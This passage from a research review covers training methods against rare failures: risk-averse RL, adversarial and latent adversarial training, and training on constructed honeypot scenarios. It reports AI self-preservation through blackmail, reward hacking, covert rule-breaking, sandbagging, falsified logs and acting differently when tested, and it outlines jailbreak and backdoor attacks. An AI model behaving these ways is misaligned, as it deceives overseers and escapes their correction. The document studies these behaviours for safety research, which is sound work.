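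### Too much caution

Like group DRO, CVaR can favour a policy that always performs badly. In the emergency example, a car that crawls along might lose 20 on every drive but never have an emergency. At α = 5%, it scores better than the current policy, although its average loss is ten times as high. At α = 0.01%, even a car that lost 9,999 on every drive would score better than the current policy.

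A milder approach keeps every episode but gives worse ones more weight. *A Risk-Sensitive Approach to Policy Optimization* (Markowitz, Gardner and colleagues, 2022) ranks episodes by return and weights them smoothly, with a parameter η that sets the degree of pessimism. At η = 0.5, an episode at the 0.01th percentile gets a weight of about 5.7 and the median episode about 0.9. CVaR at α = 5% would give them weights of 20 and 0.

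Markowitz and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks in which robots had to reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards. In five of the tasks, agents trained with η = 0.5 had a higher total reward and a lower safety cost than two standard algorithms, and in the sixth, agents trained with η = 0.25 did. Caution didn't reduce performance here, which they attribute partly to exploration, because pushing the policy away from bad outcomes kept it from settling too early on one way of acting. Higher values of η did eventually reduce reward when they combined the method with a cost limit. Collisions with hazards were common in these tasks, so the results are better evidence about avoiding frequent accidents than about avoiding rare disasters.

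### Plans that change halfway

CVaR can also favour one plan at the start of an episode and a different one later, even if nothing unexpected happens. This problem is called *time inconsistency*.

Suppose a delivery driver wants the best CVaR at α = 10%. There is an 8% chance of an early breakdown, which costs 100. Otherwise, the driver reaches a junction with two roads. The safe road always costs 10. The risky road has a 1% chance of costing 50 and otherwise costs nothing.

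| Average cost in the worst 10% | Safe road | Risky road |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated before departure | 82 | 84.6 |
| Calculated at the junction | 10 | 5 |

Before departure, breakdowns make up most of the worst 10% of outcomes. Only the very worst of the other trips fall in the remainder, so the rare loss of 50 weighs heavily and the safe road is better. At the junction, a breakdown is no longer possible, so the worst 10% includes a larger share of the other trips. The loss of 50 then weighs less, and the risky road looks better.

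An agent that recalculates CVaR at every step would therefore abandon its own plan. Several methods choose actions this way, and Luo and colleagues cite counterexamples by Lim and Malik in which this gives neither the best CVaR from the start nor the best result under a risk measure recalculated at each step. One remedy is to include the reward collected so far in the state, so that the agent can judge how the whole episode will compare with the original threshold. The policy gradient of Tamar and colleagues keeps to the original objective because it ranks complete episodes. A language model that receives a single reward at the end of its response has no earlier rewards to track.

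### Risk-averse language models

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to training with a reward model in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. Their algorithm, RA-RLHF, generates a batch of responses and updates the model only on those with the lowest returns. Like CeSoR, it starts with the full batch and gradually reduces the share it uses to α. Before this, they fine-tune the model on positive examples so that good responses are common from the start.

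GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone and other texts without toxic language. On the most negative film reviews, the average sentiment score of the continuations was −1.16 after ordinary training and −0.44 after risk-averse training. On the most toxic prompts in two other datasets, risk-averse training raised the score for non-toxic language from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83. It also raised the film review score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from −1.51 to −1.11, though this result comes from a single run.

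The improvement came with a slight loss of fluency. *Perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts normal text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. In another comparison, lowering α from 40% to 20% raised the reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

These tests measured the average response to difficult prompts. They provide little evidence about rare failures because they didn't measure how often a model gives a terrible response to a prompt it usually handles well.

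RA-RLHF requires training a separate model for each level of caution. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train one model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose a strict setting for medical advice and a relaxed one for fiction. They use the second form of CVaR, with a small network that predicts the threshold k for each prompt and α. The added parameters make the model about 1% larger.

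Their main tests used a model with 70 million parameters, which they trained at α = 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and tested at levels in between. The table gives the average score over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of responses, and higher is better.

| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Film reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-RLHF at α = 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
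| RA-RLHF at α = 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| RA-RLHF at the tested α | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the models trained separately for each level of caution. On harmlessness, training on the worst 10% gave better results than training on the worst 90%, even on the broader score, so strong caution did not hurt performance there. It may have lowered scores on film reviews, but those scores varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

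### Rare prompts and rare responses

The two methods define the tail differently, which matters for rare prompts. RA-RLHF ranks all responses in a batch together, across prompts. (Liu and colleagues describe RA-RLHF's objective as ranking responses to the same prompt, but the published algorithm ranks the whole batch.) Liu and colleagues' own method computes CVaR for each prompt and then averages over prompts.

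In the first section's example, one prompt in 1,000 concerned a live customer database. If the model responds badly to all of these prompts, RA-RLHF at α = 20% raises their share of the update from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Liu and colleagues' method leaves their share unchanged, because each prompt keeps its original weight however badly the model handles it.

Some prompts, such as a request to continue a furious review, get low scores whatever the model writes. When responses are ranked across the whole batch, responses to these prompts can fill the tail every time, so a response that is terrible for its prompt but scores slightly higher has no influence on training. Ranking responses within each prompt avoids this.

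Both methods multiply the weight of a rare bad response to an otherwise well-handled prompt by at most 1/α. At α = 20%, the share of the weight on the example's destructive command rises from one in 200,000 to one in 40,000. At α = 10%, the lowest level in Liu and colleagues' training, that share would double. At either level, a batch of 1,000 responses would still have only a 0.5% chance of containing the command, and neither method searches for it as RePULSe does with its second model.

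## Does searching for failures and training on them remove the failures?

Most of the corrections described so far need the rare case to occur on its own. Replay needs a recorded emergency, and CVaR needs one in the batch. In *adversarial training*, developers search for inputs on which the model fails, train the model on them, and search again. This works well against the failures that the search finds, and often against similar ones. Researchers disagree about whether it does much about the failures that nobody found.

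The loop has four steps:

1. People, a program or a second model search for inputs on which the current model seems to fail.
2. A judge, usually a person, decides which of these are real failures and labels them.
3. The developers retrain the model on the old data plus the new examples.
4. The search starts again on the retrained model, whose weak points may have moved.

Ordinary training minimises an average over inputs. Adversarial training, in its ideal form, minimises the loss on the worst input in some set X:

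$$\min_\theta\;\max_{x\in X}\;\ell(\theta;x)$$

This formula doesn't include how often a situation occurs. An emergency counts the same whether it happens once in 10,000 episodes or once in a billion, as long as the search can reach it. In practice nobody can compute the maximum, so the model trains on whatever the search finds. The search then acts like a proposal distribution without importance weights, because nobody knows how likely the situations it finds are in real use.

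The loop works only if the search reaches the inputs that matter and the judge recognises a catastrophe. If the judge labels a catastrophe as harmless, retraining teaches the model to allow it.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested the loop at Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth, in which no one was supposed to be injured. Injuries included illness, death and any harm at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. A smaller network, the classifier, estimated the probability that the new sentence contained an injury and blocked the sentence if the estimate was too high. The researchers deliberately chose a simple catastrophe, which was an injury that the classifier let through.

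They trained a first classifier on ordinary snippets (a prompt plus its continuation) and then attacked it in three ways:

- **By hand.** Contractors wrote snippets on a website that showed the classifier's score. They could submit one if it described an injury and scored below 5%.
- **By paraphrase.** GPT-3 rewrote the successful attacks, and the researchers kept only the versions that the classifier still accepted.
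- **With a tool.** Contractors edited snippets in an interface that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, sorted by how far each would lower the score.

| Training data | Snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories, selected for likely injuries | 166,210 | 10% |
| Attacks by hand | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% |
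| Attacks with the tool | 4,904 | 62% |

After each kind of attack, they trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary snippet for every adversarial one they added, so a larger dataset can't explain the results.

The final filters blocked any sentence with an estimated injury probability above roughly 0.2%, a threshold so strict that they also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This reduced the quality of the text very little, because the generator could write another sentence whenever one was blocked. Raters preferred the filtered text in about 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. A car with the same false-alarm rate would be much less useful, because it would brake for a quarter of harmless objects.

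### What the times and the misses show

| | First classifier | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without it | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary data | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a failure, but someone willing to spend half an hour could still get text describing an injury past the filter. If all failures were equally easy to find, the search time would be inversely proportional to the number left, so a doubling would mean that about half were gone. That estimate may not hold, because real failures differ in difficulty, and the search times don't measure failures that these contractors would never think of.

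The failures seemed to get milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier each had fooled. In the worst attack on the first classifier, a character had lost a hand, while the worst on the final classifier only hinted that a character's father had died. But the sample was small, and when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had.

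The ordinary test data consisted of 100,033 fresh snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first classifier missed two of these, the version trained on the handwritten attacks missed three, and the two later versions missed two each. Adversarial training did no visible damage to performance on ordinary data, but these counts are too small to show whether it helped. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%. If the training had halved the miss rate, the expected number of misses would have dropped only from two to one, a difference that chance could easily produce.

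Ziegler and colleagues also found that training on the handwritten attacks and the paraphrases slowed down attackers who used the tool, even before the classifier had been trained on any tool-assisted attacks. Snippets that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so its remaining failures were mostly old weaknesses that no round had fixed, rather than new ones that the training had created.

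### Why the filter still failed

The Redwood team had hoped for a filter that, as far as they could tell, never let an injury through. They later said the project fell well short of that target and regretted the positive tone of their first announcement. Random sampling still turned up injuries that the filter missed. Using the tool, one team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage that contained a plainly violent death but received an injury probability of 0.10% from the final classifier.

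They traced part of the problem to the classifier, which had only 304 million parameters and never learned the adversarial examples well. At a cut-off of 50%, it labelled more than 99% of held-out attacks made with the tool as harmless, although most of them described injuries. They also tried showing it the adversarial examples three to five times as often, with almost no effect. This is a little surprising, since extra weight should matter most for a network that can't fit all of its data, but the test was informal.

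The search had its own weaknesses. The contractors were told to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which led them to borderline cases. Many found a trick that worked and kept using it, and the team updated the target classifier only once while collecting attacks with the tool. The team now thinks many small rounds would have forced the contractors to find new tricks, and rewarding blatant injuries would have done more to remove the worst failures.

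They also suspected that much of the measured gain was superficial. The classifier may have learned to recognise the style of text that contractors produce with the tool, and become stricter only on text in that style. This would explain why attacks took longer while random failures stayed about as common. More rounds might fix this too, since only attacks that look like ordinary text would then get through.

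An automatic search would have been much cheaper than paying contractors. The researchers trained a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers disagreed, but the snippets were too similar to each other and were mostly harmless ones that one classifier had wrongly flagged. The disagreement did not show which classifier was right. RePULSe avoids this difficulty by using a reward model to score outputs, but it inherits that model's mistakes.

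The project shows that a few rounds of competent searching are not enough to remove the failures, even on an easy task. The team did not regard it as proof that adversarial training fails, because many of the problems came from choices they would make differently.

### Attacking the network from the inside

A search through inputs can miss a failure because there are too many possible inputs. *Latent adversarial training* avoids the search for a triggering input by changing the network's *activations*, the numbers that its hidden layers compute. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns the activations into an output. Training then solves

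$$\min_\theta\;\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

For each example, the algorithm finds the small change δ to the activations that most harms the output, then adjusts the network to produce the correct output despite that change. A hidden layer may represent something like "obstacle ahead" compactly, in which case one change to the activations could stand in for many unusual images.

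Some of the altered activations do not correspond to any possible input, so the network may learn to resist failures that could never happen. The limit ε is also hard to choose, because a distance between activations is hard to interpret.

Casper and colleagues tested latent training on failures that the training left out. They planted eight *trojans* in an image classifier, each of which made it give a fixed wrong answer when a certain trigger appeared in the picture. They then trained the classifier further on clean images and tested it on the triggers and on 18 kinds of attack not used in training. Because they compared many settings, they measured the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. For the unseen attacks, latent training improved this area by 68% more than training on altered images did. The advantage was also 68% for patch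 triggers, but only 1.5% for triggers that were natural features of the picture.

Latent training helped less with language models. On Redwood's injury data, its advantage over altering the word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word at the network's input) was about 1%. In a 7-billion-parameter chat model, it removed trojans better on one dataset and worse on another, and in some runs both methods made the trojans stronger. Ordinary adversarial training also often made the image classifier more vulnerable to the unseen attacks, so training against some failures can make others worse.

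Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the inner attack more specific. It looks for a change that makes the model give a particular harmful answer, rather than for any change that raises the loss. The model then learns to refuse despite the change. They tested it on *jailbreaks*, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

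| Attack | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | With latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewording by another model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Answer already begun for the model | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Added string found by automatic search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many harmful examples plus such a string | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The last column also includes attacks on the word embeddings, so the improvement can't all be attributed to latent attacks. The training lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 63.8% to 61.3%. The method needs relatively little computation. On the older Llama 2, it took nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, while a method that searched for actual attack text took more than 6,500 times as many.

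Sheshadri and colleagues also worked with five language models in which other researchers had planted a secret keyword that switched off the model's caution. The developers in this test did not know the keyword. For one model, the average safety score with the keyword present was −12.9. Ordinary training on harmless answers raised it to −8.7, while latent training raised it to 2.7. The paper also cites an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training strengthened a hidden behaviour that appeared only when the prompt indicated a certain year. Adversarial training might likewise strengthen hidden behaviour in a model that can tell tests from real use.

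A model may still have the ability behind its failures even after training makes those failures much rarer. In a separate test, the researchers trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking, then retrained them on two examples for up to 20 steps. The retraining restored about 75% of the lost performance after ordinary methods and 60% after latent training.

### Turning an agent's mistakes into new tasks

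Latent training works without examples of failure. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, take the opposite approach and build new training tasks from the mistakes that an agent makes. Their agent handles customer service for a simulated shop, where it looks up orders, exchanges products and processes returns. Three components work in a loop:

- The *Solver* is the agent in training. It attempts tasks and learns from the results with GRPO.
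- The *Controller*, a language model, reads a sample of failed and successful attempts and describes mistakes that recur, such as choosing the wrong version of a product.
- The *Proposer*, also a language model, writes new tasks that provoke those mistakes. If the agent confuses similar products, the new customer might ask for one of several shirts that differ only in size.

A generated task is useless if nobody can tell whether the agent has solved it. The Proposer therefore starts with a sequence of actions that works in the simulated shop, then writes a customer request for which that sequence is the right response.

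The Solver was a 4-billion-parameter model. The table gives its success rate on Tau2-Bench Retail, a test with the same tools and rules as the training shop but different customers and orders.

| Further training | From the original model | From a model already fine-tuned on examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4% | 74.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on general tasks | 69.0% | 68.1% |
| SENTINEL | 74.9% | 78.1% |

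Further training on general tasks made the fine-tuned model worse, which Wang and colleagues attribute to habits such as repeating the same tool call, or to exploiting flaws in the reward. Training on tasks aimed at its remaining mistakes still helped. When training started from the original model, the chance of solving a task three times in a row rose from 43.2% to 51.2%, so the agent was still far from reliable.

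These gains are on common mistakes. Wang and colleagues say their method can't guarantee coverage of rare or under-sampled scenarios, because it learns only from failures that the Solver produces. In their settings, the Controller runs after every 12 batches. If each batch holds 16 tasks with eight attempts each, that makes 1,536 attempts between runs. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts has about a 14% chance of appearing at least once among them, and a single appearance would not be a recurring pattern.

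The Controller also prioritizes mistakes that persist from round to round, so training is again weighted by frequency, this time among failures. The reward hardly reflects how severe a mistake is. Giving a customer the wrong price forfeits the same success reward as cancelling the wrong order, and the penalty for failing to verify a customer's identity is fixed at 0.5. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a few stress tests designed by people, which would deliberately bring some rare cases into the loop.

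### Does protection carry over to other failures?

The main objection to all of these methods is that they fix only the failures people find. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the *cyclic attack*, in which the attacker gets the program to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. The attack works against programs that beat every human player, and one of the researchers learned to do it without a computer. A defence should be easy to build in Go, because the rules are fixed, each turn allows a limited number of moves, and people can readily learn to avoid the trap.

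The developers of KataGo, the strongest open Go program, added positions from the attack to its training, which cut the original attacker's win rate to 0%. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained that attacker further, using 8% as much computing as the defence had taken, and raised its win rate to 92%. Its new strategy was a slight variation on the old one. Another attacker found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo needlessly give away two stones.

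Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of attack and defence. The final program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, usually in more than 95% of games. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train the program, beat it in 81% of games at a setting where the program still plays better than any human. When the program searched eight times as long before each move, that attacker won only 4% of games. The last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% even when the program searched for a very long time. All these attacks again used rings of stones. The program had trained on a huge number of rings but had not learned the general idea, which a beginner picks up from a short explanation.

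Training sometimes transfers much better in language models. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) trains a model to refuse harmful requests by adjusting some of its *attention heads*, the components that pass information between words. After training only on plainly worded harmful requests, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, so about one in 28 still succeeded. Adding two kinds of disguised request to the training raised the rejection rate only to 96.6%. The disguises hide the same sort of request, so a model that recognises the underlying request may not need training on each disguise.

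An average like this can hide a kind of attack that nearly always works. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on Llama 3 against five attacks. One attack uses a *diffusion language model*, which can fill in text in any order. Given a harmful answer, it writes prompts that could naturally have led to it. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded.

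| Training | Direct request | Search for an added string | Rewording by another model | Many random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Latent attacks | 1% | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 4% | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion-written prompts plus attacks on embeddings | 2% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

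Latent training worked well against the first four attacks but left a large gap against the fifth. Hu and colleagues closed much of that gap by training on prompts from the diffusion model and attacking the embeddings of those prompts. This improvement is not evidence of transfer, because the same generator produced both the training prompts and the attack. The combined defence also reduced the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions that the model answered, from 66% to 46%.

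Hu and colleagues prove that such a generator can replace the true distribution of prompts with a bounded error. If the two distributions differ by at most ε in the probability of any set of prompts, the average loss under attack differs by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss. This guarantees very little about rare disasters. In the emergency example, M is 10,000, and a generator that leaves out emergencies but is otherwise perfect has an ε of 0.0001. The bound is then 2, which is as large as the average loss itself.

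In *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of latent training on seven jailbreaks, scoring how harmful the answers were. Neither Sheshadri and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues had used these attacks as training data. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the method of Sheshadri and colleagues cut the score from 15.8 to 6.4 for requests in other languages, but only from 23.3 to 19.9 for requests hidden in computer code. The method of Hu and colleagues did about as well on other languages and hardly better on code, at 19.4, so its broader set of prompts had not fixed that weakness.

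Chen and colleagues think that earlier methods keep provoking the same few kinds of harmful answer. Their own method learns 512 changes to the activations at once and rewards them for having large effects that differ from one another. Some of these changes produced answers in code, others role-play or foreign languages, although nobody had asked for these. The score for requests hidden in code dropped to 6.3. When they kept only the 64 most dissimilar changes, the model was as robust as with all 512, while training with a single targeted change left it much weaker. This suggests that variety among the training failures matters more than their number. It also gives some hope for handling unknown failures, since a varied search can cover kinds of attack that its designers did not list. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their changes still explore only a limited region around the activations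 that normally occur.

How much the remaining failures matter depends on whether anyone is looking for them. The attackers in Go adapted to each defence and needed only one weakness that still worked, and the same would be true of a person trying to misuse a language model. Traffic does not adapt to a car's weak points, so accident risk depends on how often the remaining failures come up in ordinary use. Removing the common ones would help even if a determined attacker could still find others. Most of these experiments did not measure how often failures occur in ordinary use. Ziegler and colleagues did, but each classifier had only two or three misses, too few to tell whether training on nearly 19,000 adversarial examples had changed the rate.

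## Do language models trained on constructed dangerous scenarios behave safely in real ones?

An AI agent can run for years without a real chance to blackmail an employee or break into another firm's servers. Developers can't wait for one, so they write such situations and train the model on them. This reliably improves behaviour in similar written situations. How far the improvement carries over to other situations seems to depend on how varied the training is and whether it explains why the right action is right. But most of the evidence comes from other constructed scenarios, and several real failures in 2026 happened in circumstances that the developers' tests had not covered.

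Constructed scenarios give the training data some coverage of rare dangers, which replay and reweighting can't provide. But the real situations are still missing from the data, so whether a model behaves safely in them depends on how well it generalises from the constructed ones.

### Why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had language models work as email agents in fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learns from emails that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes threatened to reveal the affair. Researchers call such a scenario a *honeypot* because it offers a tempting opportunity to misbehave. It is also *agentic*, meaning the model acts through tools such as email instead of only answering questions.

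In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the misconduct in Claude 4's training. They considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded it, some other part of the training had, or the safety training had a gap. They now think the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of the safety training consisted of chats without tools, and better safety data reduced the misconduct. Further reinforcement learning also reduced it, which would be odd if reinforcement learning had caused it.

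Researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn against people. In one honeypot, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Its safety training seems to have been tied partly to the Claude character, so the training had less effect when the model played a different one.

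### Safe in chat, unsafe with tools

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. Safety training on chat-like prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but its misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, which kept the cheating from spreading into other misconduct.

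A model can refuse a request in words and still carry it out in the same run. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models simulated tools in areas such as medicine, finance and law. One model wrote that it had to follow data protection rules but also called the tools that fetch and export the protected records. The researchers then instructed the models to check that every action was authorised and to explain any refusal instead of calling a tool, but in 219 runs a model still refused in words and made a forbidden call.

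The measure is strict because it scores only the final message, so a model that fetches the records and then declines to share them also counts as a contradiction. But when a model can delete records or send money, refusing after it has acted is too late to prevent harm.

Closing this gap may not require fully realistic agentic scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to existing chat exercises with harmful requests. The tools were useless for the task, and a human user was still present. Even so, the model improved slightly but significantly faster on the honeypots than it did when trained on the plain exercises.

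Two other studies found that what agents learn about safety can carry over to new settings and survive later training. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) took several defences that used the same 55 file-system tasks and tested them against attacks in eight other settings, including databases and online shops. Without a defence, between 41% and 63% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. An existing method, MAGE, cut this to between 16% and 34%, and the paper's own method did better in nearly every setting. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on legitimate requests that carry a risk of serious side effects. The researchers expected later training for helpfulness to erase most of the gains from safety training, but 84% survived.

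### Copies of the test or advice about dilemmas

An obvious way to prevent blackmail is to train models on situations like the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of these, each giving an AI a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a competing system. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI didn't act unethically. This lowered the average rate of misconduct across honeypot tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%.

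The researchers then changed how they produced the responses. The model wrote the examples with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, honesty and human oversight, and they removed this instruction before training. The AI in the examples still declined the bait, but was more likely to discuss why. Training on these responses reduced misconduct to about 3%.

In a third dataset, which contained no honeypots, the AI advised a *user* who faced an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight.

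| Training data | Size in tokens | Misconduct on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar honeypots, bait declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar honeypots, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice dataset worked as well on the test as training on the largest honeypot dataset, with one twenty-eighth of the tokens, even though the advice data looked much less like the test. It also did better on a broader automated audit for other kinds of misconduct, which training on honeypots had not reduced.

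Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on constructed honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell to almost zero. In situations very different from the honeypots, it still misbehaved much more often than later models that had not been trained on such examples. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on copies of a test risky, because it makes the test less useful for detecting a problem without removing much of the problem.

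The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude drafted the advice, reviewed it against the relevant part of its *constitution*, the document in which Anthropic describes how the model should behave, and then rewrote it. Training on the first drafts instead raised misconduct from about 1% to 19%, almost as high as with no training at all. Because the rewriting changed several things at once, this comparison can't separate the effect of better reasons from the effect of better answers.

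Models that do better on blackmail scenarios may still misbehave in other ways. In a follow-up to the original scenarios, researchers at Anthropic documented agents that altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a human standing in for them.

### Explanations and rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested the effect of reasons more directly. They start from the premise that examples alone don't determine what a model should learn from them. They trained two copies of a small model on different documents, then trained both on the same conversations, in which an AI prefers some cheeses to others. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by affordability, and the second's by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions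 on politics.

They then applied the method to an agent that discovers it may be replaced and could leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The documents explained why an AI shouldn't let concern for its own survival distort its judgement. The examples that followed were simple conversations without tools. The table gives the rate of misconduct for two 32-billion-parameter models.

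| Training | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the examples came close to this on their own. The advantage of adding the documents shrank as the number of examples grew. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3 also came close to zero misconduct without the documents. The documents added 41 million tokens of text, so the method reduces the need for examples more than the need for computing. This may still be worthwhile for rare dangers, because developers lack examples of them.

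Li and colleagues tested whether adding more rules works as well as explaining the existing ones. They started from five rules and added either reasons for each rule or many more detailed rules, keeping the two versions the same length. Both additions reduced misconduct, but they differed more in how often the model twisted a rule to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with the five rules alone, 12% with the detailed rules added and 2% with the reasons added. For Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.

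The explanations don't have to mention the dangerous situation. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers are unsure which features of the stories matter, or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

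### Training a model not to act in secret

In a similar experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, tried to train a model not to *scheme*, or secretly pursue goals that its developers didn't intend. Schoen and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. As a stand-in for scheming, they measured *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They taught OpenAI's o3 model written principles against such behaviour and trained it to reason about them before acting. Then they tested it on 26 kinds of task, in more than 180 environments designed to be very different from the training.

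The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal that researchers had given it, although further probing still uncovered misbehaviour. Improvement on such different tasks is among the best evidence that this kind of training can generalise broadly.

The model often recognised the tests, sometimes writing in its reasoning before it acted that the situation looked like a test of alignment. Schoen and colleagues found causal evidence that the model takes covert actions less often when it thinks it is being tested than when it doesn't. They couldn't rule out that this awareness explained part of the drop in covert actions after training, and they didn't estimate how much. The improvement could therefore be smaller in real use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

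Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, tracked this awareness during an earlier stage of o3's training, which taught the model to solve hard problems and contained no safety exercises. During that stage, the share of safety tests in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. They use *metagaming* to mean the wider habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that the scenario doesn't mention.

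Between that stage and its release, o3 received further training, separate from the experiment against covert actions, which didn't eliminate metagaming. In a task that pressures the agent to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly changed, from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a third test, where the model learns that a high score would prevent its release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

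Even the good result on the falsified log could mean either that the model learned to act well for the intended reasons or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell these explanations apart. Adversarial training can likewise hide a planted behaviour instead of removing it.

### What does the model think the test is for?

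A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use, and found that all six behaved worse in the tests. The tests involved long tasks in which the agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

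Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose raised its success rate substantially, and naming a false purpose lowered it. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misidentified the purpose. For example, a model might recognise a safety test but treat following every instruction, including a dangerous one, as the right answer.

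This seems to conflict with the o3 results, where awareness of being tested reduced misconduct. A model that recognised those tests may usually have guessed their purpose too. A better score after training on constructed scenarios can mean that the model has become more careful or better at working out what such scenarios reward. Only greater care would help in a real, ungraded situation.

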